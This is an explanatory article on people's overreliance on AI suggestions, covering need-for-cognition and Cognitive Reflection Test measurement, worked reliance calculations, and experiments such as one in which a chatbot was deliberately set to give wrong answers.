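# Need for cognition, cognitive reflection and overreliance on AI

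## Overreliance and the two thinking traits: the basic concepts

Overreliance on AI means accepting a wrong suggestion from an AI system. People differ in how often they do this, and researchers often try to explain the difference with two traits. Need for cognition (NFC) is a stable tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to question an intuitive first answer and replace it when it is wrong. Whether these traits protect people from overreliance matters for the design of AI tools, because several proposed remedies make users think harder, and these may work best for users who already like thinking.

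In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. When it failed, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing the ingredient with the second most, giving an estimated carbohydrate reduction and a flavour score for each substitute. Suppose a meal contains rice, chicken and carrots, and the AI leaves out the rice and offers substitutes for the carrots. Nothing about the suggestion looks wrong. One participant might accept it, while another might look back at the photograph and pick the rice. On questions like this, participants who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with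 49% for those who worked without any AI.

Overreliance also happens outside laboratories. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented, and warn of programmers who accept generated code with security holes.

### Counting overreliance in ten decisions

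Overreliance in this sense is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a tool and still use its output because a deadline is close. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reports therefore explained less than a fifth of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour directly.

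Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting a correct suggestion. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, according to the definition Raees and Papangelis (2026) use in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. It is not a moderate amount of reliance between the two errors.

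Take ten invented yes-or-no questions. A person answers each one alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer.

| Question | First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | agreed throughout |
| 2 | right | right | right | agreed throughout |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | switched to good advice |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | switched to good advice |
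| 5 | wrong | right | wrong | underreliance |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | overrode bad advice |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | overrode bad advice |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | overreliance, after a right first answer |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance, or a shared mistake |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance, or a shared mistake |

The AI was wrong on five questions and the person gave its answer on three of them, so the overreliance rate is 3/5, or 60%. The AI was right on the other five and the person rejected its answer once, so the underreliance rate is 1/5, or 20%. Reliance was appropriate in six cases out of ten. The person's final answer matched the AI's in seven cases out of ten, but that 70% is nearly useless on its own because it combines agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones. A person who accepts every answer has an underreliance rate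 of 0% and an overreliance rate of 100%.

When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong suggestion leaves the right one. The meal task offered about ten ingredients, so a participant could reject a wrong suggestion from the AI and still choose a wrong answer. Less overreliance therefore does not always mean more correct answers.

Questions 9 and 10 are where researchers disagree. The person had already made the mistake before the AI made it too, so did the AI cause anything? Under the stricter definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), overreliance occurs only when someone abandons a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the matching formulas:

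- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice. Here that is questions 6 and 7 out of 6, 7 and 8, or 67%.
- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice. Here that is questions 3 and 4 out of 3, 4 and 5, also 67%.

Strict overreliance is 100% minus relative self-reliance, which gives 33% in this example. The same person therefore overrelies 60% of the time under the simple definition and 33% under the strict one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simple definition and ten used the strict one.

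The strict count captures a real phenomenon. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which the AI's advice was mostly wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, people with access to the AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer of them right, so some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have reached.

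But the strict count can miss some of the AI's influence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning, and the person at question 9 might have caught the mistake if the AI had not agreed with it. The strict rates also require a first answer. Asking for one before showing the AI's is itself a cognitive forcing function, a step built into an interface to make the user think before accepting a suggestion, so the measurement may change the behaviour it is supposed to record. For data without first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows that researchers can compare people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. This works for averages but cannot identify which individuals changed their minds.

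Overreliance and underreliance are harder to identify with chatbots, since a long answer can be partly right and users can adopt only part of it. For AI-assisted writing, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts missing an error as overreliance and correcting a text that has no errors as underreliance.

### Motivation, reflection and ability

Need for cognition (NFC) describes how much people want to think hard, rather than how well they can. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, pooled decades of studies and found a correlation of 0.19 between NFC and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This means the two share less than 4% of their variation. Many people who enjoy hard thinking are of average ability, and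 many clever people avoid it when they can.

Cognitive reflection is closer to an ability than NFC is, partly because researchers measure it with problems that have right answers. In one problem, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Two thirds of participants in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) answered that the hammer costs $30, but it costs $15. The arithmetic is easy once a person doubts their first answer. Meyer and colleagues argue that this readiness to doubt is separable from mathematical skill, whereas Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, attribute the test's predictive power to numeric ability. Either way, the concepts overlap, since scores on the reflection test rose with both fluid intelligence and NFC in *When Cognitive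 Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*.

The plate of rice, chicken and carrots illustrates the difference between missing knowledge, low NFC and a failure of reflection reasonably well. A participant who does not know that rice has more carbohydrate than carrots lacks knowledge, and motivation cannot supply it on the spot. A second participant knows this but does not feel like going over the photograph again, which is low NFC. A third would happily go over it, but the AI's answer felt right and they never doubted it, which is a failure of reflection.

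### Why people might judge the AI and not the answer

Buçinca and colleagues explain overreliance with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic, and relies on shortcuts that work well for most daily decisions. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it sparingly because it takes effort. Checking an AI's suggestions properly requires System 2 thinking for each one. It is much easier to form one general opinion of the AI ("it's usually good at this") and rely on that every time. Users quickly form a good opinion of an AI that is right three times in four, and then accept its errors along with its correct suggestions. On this account, explanations may even increase overreliance, because a user who never reads them still notices that the system offers reasons and takes that as a sign of competence.

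If this is correct, acceptance should depend more on the AI's reputation than on the content of its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. Participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the chatbot that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong. Participants used the chatbot's track record when feedback revealed it, but did not infer it from the arguments alone. This fits the dual-process account but does not prove it, because the questions were deliberately hard (students in a pretest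 got 47% right with two options to choose from), and participants may have been unable to check the answers, not just unwilling.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a rival explanation, that overreliance is a strategic choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with the task against what they stand to gain. If so, overreliance should fall when checking takes less effort or mistakes have worse consequences. The "I don't know" experiments give this some support, since participants who earned money for accuracy sought AI advice less and answered more accurately. They still admitted ignorance far less often than people with no AI available, so the money did not remove the whole effect.

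Need for cognition (NFC) fits both accounts. According to *Yes, I Can*, people low in NFC tend to trust a source's status instead of scrutinising what it tells them, which closely matches the general-impression shortcut. *Domain-general cognitive motivation* describes people as differing in how heavily they weigh mental effort, which adds a personality trait to the strategic account. Cognitive reflection arguably fits the dual-process account better, because a person who never doubts an answer never considers whether checking it is worth the effort. But neither account guarantees that keen thinkers will put their effort into checking the AI. In the meal task, they could think hard about which of the AI's four substitutes was best without ever asking whether it had picked the right ingredient.

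### A trait that predicts overreliance, and a trait that changes a remedy

"People high in need for cognition overrely less" and "forcing people to think helps those high in need for cognition more" sound like versions of one claim. They are independent, and either can be true without the other. When a trait goes with less overreliance, statisticians speak of a main effect. When a trait changes how much an intervention does, they call it moderation, and the trait a moderator. Invented averages show the difference:

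| Overreliance rate | Low NFC, plain interface | High NFC, plain interface | Low NFC, with intervention | High NFC, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect only | 60% | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| Moderation | 50% | 50% | 45% | 25% |

In the upper row, high-NFC users overrely 20 percentage points less than low-NFC users on either interface, and the intervention reduces overreliance by 15 points for everyone. In the lower row, NFC does not predict overreliance on the plain interface, but the intervention reduces it by 5 points for low-NFC users and 25 for high-NFC users, which creates a 20-point gap. The two right-hand columns have the same values in both rows, so a researcher who studied only the new interface could not tell the two situations apart.

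Establishing moderation requires an interaction test, which checks whether the 25-point drop differs from the 5-point drop by more than chance would produce. A significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in the other is not enough, because equal drops can fall on either side of the significance threshold when one group is smaller or its answers vary more. Buçinca and colleagues tested the high-NFC and low-NFC halves of their sample separately and concluded that cognitive motivation moderates the effect of their designs, but they reported no interaction test.

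Later writers have also taken that experiment as evidence for a main effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it when they say that users with less need for cognition are more likely to overrely. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) also presents lower overreliance among high-NFC people as an existing finding. But the experiment's NFC analysis was about who benefits from forcing, and on the plain interface, high-NFC participants followed the AI's wrong advice more often when choosing which ingredient to replace. Better evidence for a main effect comes from Jones and colleagues, whose high-NFC participants were best at resisting persuasion. However, their chatbots sometimes argued for the right answer, and a person who resists all advice overrelies less but underrelies more.

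Studies often report such results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio (OR) divides one group's odds by another's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The odds are 0.400/0.600 = 0.667 without explanations and 0.377/0.623 = 0.605 with them, so the OR is 0.605/0.667 = 0.91. An OR of 1 means no difference, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 1.20, so the data are compatible with explanations making correct overriding somewhat less common, somewhat more common, or no different. The paper also reports an interaction test of whether explanations changed people's willingness to follow the AI differently when it was right than when it was wrong. The test detected no difference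 (p = .387).

Odds ratios can also show how a trait relates to accuracy. In the writing experiment on forcing functions, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a disposition related to the two traits here, were less accurate in judging AI output (odds ratio 0.72). From a starting accuracy of 70%, multiplying the odds by 0.72 lowers accuracy to about 63%, so this ratio does not mean 28% fewer correct answers.

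Whether there is moderation can depend on the scale used. In the "main effect only" row above, both groups improve by 15 percentage points. But the intervention's odds ratio is 0.55 for low-NFC users (from 60% to 45%) and 0.50 for high-NFC users (from 40% to 25%), so its effect on the odds is slightly larger for high-NFC users.

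## What the need for cognition scale and the Cognitive Reflection Test measure

Psychologists measure need for cognition by asking people to describe themselves, and cognitive reflection by giving them problems to solve. Either score can be misleading, since people can flatter themselves on a questionnaire, and they can get a trick problem right because they are good at algebra or have seen it before.

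### The need for cognition scale

John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the original need for cognition scale in 1982. According to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018), they wrote 45 statements about thinking and kept the 34 that separated university faculty, expected to score high, from assembly-line workers, expected to score low. Cacioppo, Petty and Kao shortened the scale to 18 statements in *The efficient assessment of need for cognition* (1984). Scores on the two versions correlate at 0.95, and the 18-item form is now standard.

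On the need for cognition scale, people rate how well each of 18 statements describes them, from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic) to 5 (extremely characteristic). Ratings for statements like "I prefer complex to simple problems" are counted unchanged, but half of the statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun", are reverse-scored, so a rating of 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4. This keeps people who agree with everything from getting a high score. Someone who gives every statement a 5 averages exactly 3, the middle of the scale.

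Most people who take part in online studies place themselves above that middle. The item averages that Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues report give a mean of about 3.6 for 821 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 3.4 for 476 Britons on Prolific, two websites where researchers recruit paid participants. When an experiment divides its sample into a high-NFC half and a low-NFC half, as Buçinca and colleagues did, the "low" half can therefore include people who are mildly keen on thinking. A person who averages 3.3, for example, would probably be in the low half of the American sample.

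Some of the variation in NFC scores has little to do with how much people enjoy thinking. Among 221 of the Americans, NFC correlated at 0.23 with a questionnaire that detects people who describe themselves too favourably. In another British sample, it correlated at 0.30 with education. Neither correlation is large, but its correlations with behaviour are often no larger.

### What the short forms lose

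Eighteen statements take people almost two minutes, and some experiments on AI assistance use only four or five. The first cost is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people and not from chance. Researchers usually estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers to different items agree with each other and when there are more items. If *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them:

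alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues picked out the six best statements, which had an average correlation of 0.60 in the American sample and 0.50 in the British one. For the other twelve the averages were 0.41 and 0.31. Putting these into the formula gives the reliability to expect from a four- or five-item form:

| Form | Reliability, US | Reliability, UK |
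|---|---|---|
| All 18 items (measured) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Best six items (measured) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Five items as good as the best six | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Four items as good as the best six | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Five items like the other twelve | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Four items like the other twelve | 0.74 | 0.64 |

A short form can be nearly as reliable as the full scale or clearly less reliable, depending on which statements the researchers chose. Readers cannot tell which is the case if a paper reports neither the statements nor the alpha.

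The second drawback is that the short form may not have been checked against the long one. The Wabash National Study, a survey of American liberal-arts students that used the 18-item form, warns against picking out individual questions for this reason. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues did check their six-item form. After correcting for the items the two forms share, they found that scores on the six items correlated with scores on all 18 at 0.85 in the American sample and 0.77 in the British one.

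They also describe two cases where unvalidated forms seem to have hidden a real effect. In an unpublished study, a two-item version failed to show that NFC changes how people respond to political cues, while longer versions showed it reliably. A large replication project used a six-item version, which was less reliable than the full scale, and could not reproduce a classic finding that NFC changes how much argument strength affects persuasion. Other researchers then recovered the effect with all 18 items. Both cases involve moderation effects, as does the claim that forcing people to think helps high-NFC users more.

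### Frederick's three problems

Frederick (2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. It has three problems, and the score is the number of right answers.

| Problem | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
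| Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half? | day 24 | day 47 |

The bat-and-ball problem has the same structure as the drill and hammer in the previous section. The tempting answer comes from subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Writing *b* for the price of the ball in dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, and so:

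*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10  
2*b* = 0.10  
*b* = 0.05

Frederick argued that the wrong answer comes to mind first, even for people who end up with the right one. Participants who worked on paper often crossed out 10 cents and wrote 5, but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed that 10 cents was a tempting wrong answer.

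Between 2003 and 2005 he collected scores from 3,428 people, most of them American students. The overall average was 1.24 out of 3, and averages ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A third of participants scored zero. The test is therefore rather coarse, since it has only four possible scores and doesn't measure differences among people who scored zero, the largest group.

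### Reflection, arithmetic or intelligence?

To solve the bat-and-ball problem, a person has to doubt the answer "10 cents" and then work out "5 cents". Frederick thought the first step was the hard one, and that catching the error was practically the same as solving the problem. Critics replied that many people fail at the second step, in which case the CRT is mostly a short maths test.

In *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, Sinayev and Peters separated reflection from calculation by looking at which wrong answers people gave. For example, someone might attempt five problems and give the tempting answer to two, a different wrong answer to one, and the right answer to two. They avoided the tempting answer on three of the five problems, so their reflection score is 60%. Two of those three answers were right, so their calculation score is 67%. Across two studies, the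 reflection score did not help predict good decisions once numeric ability was taken into account. The reflection score had a reliability of only 0.48, which would make any predictor look weak, but a statistical model that allows for measurement error gave similar results.

In *The false allure of fast lures*, Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020) gave 252 people six problems in the style of the CRT, mixed with 18 ordinary maths problems from a graduate admissions test. If reflection were a separate ability, people's rankings on the two sets should differ somewhat, but they hardly did. The estimated correlation between the underlying abilities was 0.90, and it was 0.92 among 1,286 people preparing for the admissions test. A tempting wrong answer also didn't make a problem better at predicting other reasoning. The five CRT-style problems that worked as intended and the five best maths problems without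 a tempting answer both correlated at 0.52 with a set of reasoning and choice tasks.

Attali and Bar-Hillel then joined Frederick and two other researchers in an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute design together. The results, published as Meyer and colleagues (2024), largely supported Frederick's position. The 4,407 participants took an eight-item CRT and an equally difficult maths test without tempting answers. When both scores were in the same equation, the maths test predicted numeracy better, with a weight of 0.51 against 0.22 for the CRT. The CRT better predicted performance on trick questions that need no maths, with a weight of 0.46 against 0.12 for the maths test. It also better predicted choices about money and risk, and beliefs about religion and the paranormal.

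In the second stage of the same study, Meyer and colleagues told participants which problems they had got wrong and let them try again. Participants no longer needed to doubt their first answers, but they still had to do the maths. The revised scores resembled maths scores more closely and were much less related to performance on the non-mathematical trick questions, which suggests that the original scores had captured some willingness to doubt. However, the average score rose only from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. Participants corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes, so knowing that an answer was wrong was usually not enough to solve the problem.

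CRT scores also overlap with measures of general intelligence. In Frederick's data, they correlated at 0.43 with a 12-minute intelligence test that employers use and at 0.46 with the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, pooled many such results and calculated that intelligence and numerical ability together explain 69% of the variation in cognitive reflection scores. They found no evidence of a separate reflection factor. Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, likewise found that largely the same traits account for performance on the CRT and on a numeracy test without tempting answers. However, Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*,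 found that the CRT predicted errors on classic reasoning problems better than measures of cognitive ability did, and that it explained some of the variation in performance that those measures did not.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Differences in CRT scores probably reflect mostly ability, but the adversarial collaboration gives good reason to think that a smaller part reflects the habit of doubting a first answer. Researchers studying overreliance are interested in that habit. If people with high CRT scores accept fewer wrong suggestions from an AI, they may be more inclined to doubt it, or they may be better at finding the error once they look. A study needs a separate measure of numeracy or intelligence to distinguish these explanations, and the problem is worse when the AI gives advice on CRT problems themselves.

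### Versions without maths

Some researchers responded to the critics by writing trick questions that need little or no calculation. For example, if you are in a race and overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? "First" comes to mind, but the answer is second. Thomson and Oppenheimer developed an alternative test in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (2016), partly because the original overlaps with numeracy. Sirota and colleagues published a verbal version in 2021.

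Meyer and colleagues consider their eight non-mathematical questions an improvement on both. Scores on these questions correlated with the CRT at 0.88 after a correction for unreliability, which is hard to explain if the CRT measures only mathematical ability. They acknowledge that their strongest claims depend heavily on such corrections. Removing the maths also does not stop the test from measuring general intelligence, since Otero and colleagues got similar results for verbal and numerical versions.

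### People who already know the answers

The bat-and-ball problem has appeared in bestselling books and thousands of online surveys. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, asked 142 online volunteers whether they recognised the test's three problems. More than half had seen at least one, and they averaged 2.36 out of 3, compared with 1.48 for those who had seen none. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found that 44% of 2,272 people had come across the test or something similar, and that these people scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the rest.

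People who remember the answer to a CRT problem don't need to reflect, but in Stieger and Reips's data, experience with such tasks explained only about 3% of the variation in scores. The experienced participants were also younger and better educated, which may account for part of their advantage. Prior exposure raises average scores more than it changes how individuals rank, at least in a general population. It is a greater concern with professional survey-takers. On the same six CRT-style problems, Attali and Bar-Hillel's Mechanical Turk workers got 62% right and their graduate-school candidates 52%. Attali and Bar-Hillel recommend against using Frederick's original three problems to study reflection on Mechanical Turk. Many experiments on AI advice recruit participants from such platforms.

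### Why enjoying thought and passing the test are different things

Scores on the CRT and the NFC questionnaire correlate only weakly, though they should agree closely if both measure NFC. Meyer and colleagues describe the CRT as originally a behavioural measure of NFC, which the questionnaire measures through self-report. Frederick found a correlation of 0.22 among 944 people who took both. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found 0.26 among 299, and cite earlier results between 0.22 and 0.28. At those values, the two measures share between 5% and 8% of their variation.

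The correlation of 0.26 is low partly because the measures are noisy. If the six-item NFC form has a reliability of 0.87, as Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found, and a three-item CRT has a reliability of 0.6, which is a guess, then the correlation with perfect measures would be about 0.36, still far from 1.

The main reason is probably that people cannot report what they fail to notice. Someone who answers "10 cents" does not notice a lapse in thinking. People who give this answer guess that a high proportion of others would solve the problem, which shows how easy it seemed to them. The same person may spend weekends on chess and philosophy and truthfully give "I prefer complex to simple problems" a 5. An accountant who dislikes hard thinking, on the other hand, may check every sum out of professional habit and score 3 out of 3.

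People also judge themselves against those around them, and differ in what they count as a lot of thought. Frederick asked some participants how long they deliberate before reaching a conclusion, on a scale from −5 (much less than the average participant) to +5 (much more). Women rated themselves higher than men did (1.16 against 0.45), but across his studies they scored lower on the CRT (1.03 against 1.47). Women's and men's scores on the NFC scale did not differ significantly.

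Because the two traits differ, a study that finds no effect of NFC on overreliance has not ruled out an effect of cognitive reflection. Nor does an effect of CRT scores show that enjoying thought protects people against overreliance.

### How noisy measures shrink a correlation

Even when a trait does affect overreliance, imperfect measurement makes the connection look weaker than it is. Random error moves some people up the ranking and others down, regardless of where they belong. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the expected result is:

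observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the trait measure × reliability of the outcome measure)

Suppose the true correlation between NFC and resistance to wrong advice is 0.30, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, and the measure of overreliance has one of 0.6. Then:

observed *r* = 0.30 × √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.30 × 0.648 = 0.19

With perfect measures, the correlation would be 0.30 and the trait would explain 9% of the variation in behaviour. Here the correlation is 0.19, so the trait appears to explain less than 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual significance threshold, researchers need about 85 people if it is 0.30 and more than 200 if it is 0.19. Splitting people at the median into high and low groups weakens the correlation further. If scores are normally distributed, the split multiplies the correlation by about 0.8, lowering it to 0.155.

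The outcome is often the weaker of the two measures. Experimenters usually make the AI right most of the time so that participants have a reason to use it, which often leaves only a few wrong suggestions for scoring each person. With four wrong suggestions, someone who would accept half of them in the long run has a 31% chance of accepting one or none and looking careful, and a 31% chance of accepting three or four and looking gullible. They have only a 38% chance of accepting two, the score that matches their long-run rate.

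The alpha formula shows roughly how much extra trials would help. If people's responses to any two wrong suggestions correlate at 0.2 (an invented but plausible figure), four trials give a reliability of 0.50 and twelve give 0.75. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.7, the observed correlation would be 0.18 with four trials and 0.22 with twelve.

Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Attali and Bar-Hillel observed a correlation of 0.57 between their maths and reasoning scores, which had reliabilities of 0.91 and 0.63, and estimated a corrected correlation of 0.76. The correction increases the uncertainty along with the estimate, so it cannot turn a non-significant result into evidence of an effect. It also accounts only for random error. A participant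 who exaggerates their love of thinking on all 18 statements gives very consistent answers, and adding more statements would not make their score more accurate.

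## Consulting, checking and rejecting an AI's answer: where need for cognition matters

Even a perfectly reliable overreliance score does not show how someone came to accept a wrong answer. With a tool like ChatGPT, people first decide whether to consult it. They may then check its answer, for example by working the problem themselves. Finally, they follow the answer or override it with a different one.

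Suppose Ann and Ben each face ten questions on which the AI would be wrong. Ann consults it on eight of them and follows it on four. Ben consults it on four and follows it every time. Both adopt four wrong answers, but Ann rejected half of what she saw and Ben rejected nothing. Their totals are equal because:

share of wrong answers adopted = share consulted × share followed after consulting

For Ann this is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and for Ben 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4. A trait like need for cognition (NFC) could lower the product through either factor, and a drop in one would mean something quite different from a drop in the other. The formula leaves out checking because the final answer doesn't show whether it happened. People can check an answer and miss the error, or override it on a hunch.

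### An optional chatbot that was wrong half the time

The best data on these steps come from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 preprint by Shaw and Nave. They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In total, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at reasoning problems (trials).

Each participant worked through seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), reworded so that fewer people would recognise them. Most participants had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each problem and could ignore it or ask it anything. Shaw and Nave had given the model hidden instructions for each problem. If a participant asked about the problem on the screen, the chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short and confident explanation. Because the errors were planted, the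 results do not depend on how good GPT-4o is at such problems.

A participant given a problem like the bat and the ball might ask the chatbot and read that the ball costs 10 cents. Adding up the two prices would expose the error within seconds. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Shaw stressed that participants needed only a little verification to tell whether the chatbot was right. But if a participant's own first thought was 10 cents, the chatbot's answer will match it.

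Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep control of the reasoning, as with a calculator. They also propose that AI works as a "System 3" alongside intuition and deliberation, though the experimental results don't depend on that theory.

### What the chatbot did to accuracy

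In Study 1, 359 people worked on problems in a university laboratory, 238 with a chatbot and 121 without. Those without one got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with one got 71.0% right when the chatbot's answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. These figures cover all trials, including those in which the participant never opened the chat.

Participants could not know beforehand whether the chatbot would be right. They consulted it on 54.4% of the trials where it would be right and 52.8% of those where it would be wrong. After consulting it, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They therefore followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all the trials where the chatbot would be wrong (0.528 × 0.798).

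Accuracy on trials where people left the chat closed can be calculated from the same figures. When the AI was correct, people consulted it and followed its answer on 0.544 × 0.927 = 50.4% of trials, which accounts for 50.4 percentage points of the 71.0% accuracy. The remaining 20.6 points must have come from the 45.6% of trials without a consultation, so accuracy on those was 20.6/45.6, or 45%, almost the same as the 45.8% for people who had no chatbot. For trials with a wrong AI, the calculation gives between 44% and 50%, depending on how many of the overrides were right.

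The chatbot therefore seems to have made little difference when people didn't consult it. Its wrong answers lowered overall accuracy by 14.3 points (from 45.8% to 31.5%), and the whole drop must then have come from the 52.8% of trials on which people did consult it. That means people lost about 27 right answers for every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer (14.3/0.528). They followed the chatbot in 80 of those 100 cases, but in most of the remaining 53 (80 minus 27) they would probably have been wrong without it too. The 80% rate is overreliance in the simple sense, while the 27 cases are closer to the strict sense, in which the AI's advice displaces a right answer.

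Shaw and Nave classify every case in which someone followed a wrong AI answer as "surrender", but they did not observe whether people scrutinised the answer first. Someone who worked through the problem, wrongly arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered.

Confidence ratings offer indirect evidence that many participants did not check the AI's answers. People with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people without one, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In Study 3, which recorded confidence after each problem, people were no less confident when the AI was wrong than when it was right (p = .68). Effective checking should have lowered their confidence when the AI was wrong. However, this result cannot distinguish people who did not check from people who checked and missed the error.

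### Who opened the chatbot

After the problems, participants completed a five-item NFC questionnaire, three questions about trust in AI and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. In Study 1 they also completed a questionnaire on need for closure, the desire for definite answers. The table gives the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait, and "n.s." marks results that were not statistically significant.

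| Study 1 | Consulting the chatbot | Being right when the AI was wrong | Following the AI once consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (n.s.) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (n.s.) | 1.96 | 0.23 |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 |
| Need for closure | 0.96 (n.s.) | 0.84 (n.s.) | 2.11 |

People high in need for cognition opened the chatbot less often and did better when it was wrong. But once they had consulted it, they were not significantly less likely than others to follow it (p = .41). Fluid intelligence was strongly linked to rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers, but not significantly linked to consulting it.

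Avoiding the chatbot seems to explain only a small part of why high-NFC participants did better on wrong-AI trials. Taken at face value, an odds ratio of 1.86 raises accuracy from 31.5% to about 46%, a gain of 15 points. An odds ratio of 0.65 lowers consultation from 52.8% to about 42%, so a person one standard deviation higher in NFC avoids roughly 11 consultations in every 100 wrong-AI trials. Each avoided consultation improves the chance of a right answer by something like 24 to 35 points, so avoidance accounts for about 3 or 4 of the 15 points. This calculation is rough because the statistical model's odds ratios describe individuals and not group averages, but the effect of avoidance would have to be several times larger to explain the result.

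The rest of the gain must come from rejecting more wrong answers or from solving more problems without help. The second explanation would not require any special resistance to AI. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes that measures of cognitive reflection consistently correlate with NFC, and the weak correlation described earlier was with the CRT itself. People who enjoy thinking should therefore do better on these problems even without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave could test this by relating NFC to accuracy among the 121 people who had no chatbot, but their main text does not report that analysis.

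The link between NFC and consulting is itself not very secure. In Study 2, 485 participants, some in the laboratory and some online, had access to the chatbot on all but one problem. Higher NFC was again associated with less use, but not significantly (p = .10). Shaw and Nave also compared the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice with the 170 who used it once or never. The frequent users averaged 3.36 on the NFC scale and the others 3.57 (p < 10⁻⁹).

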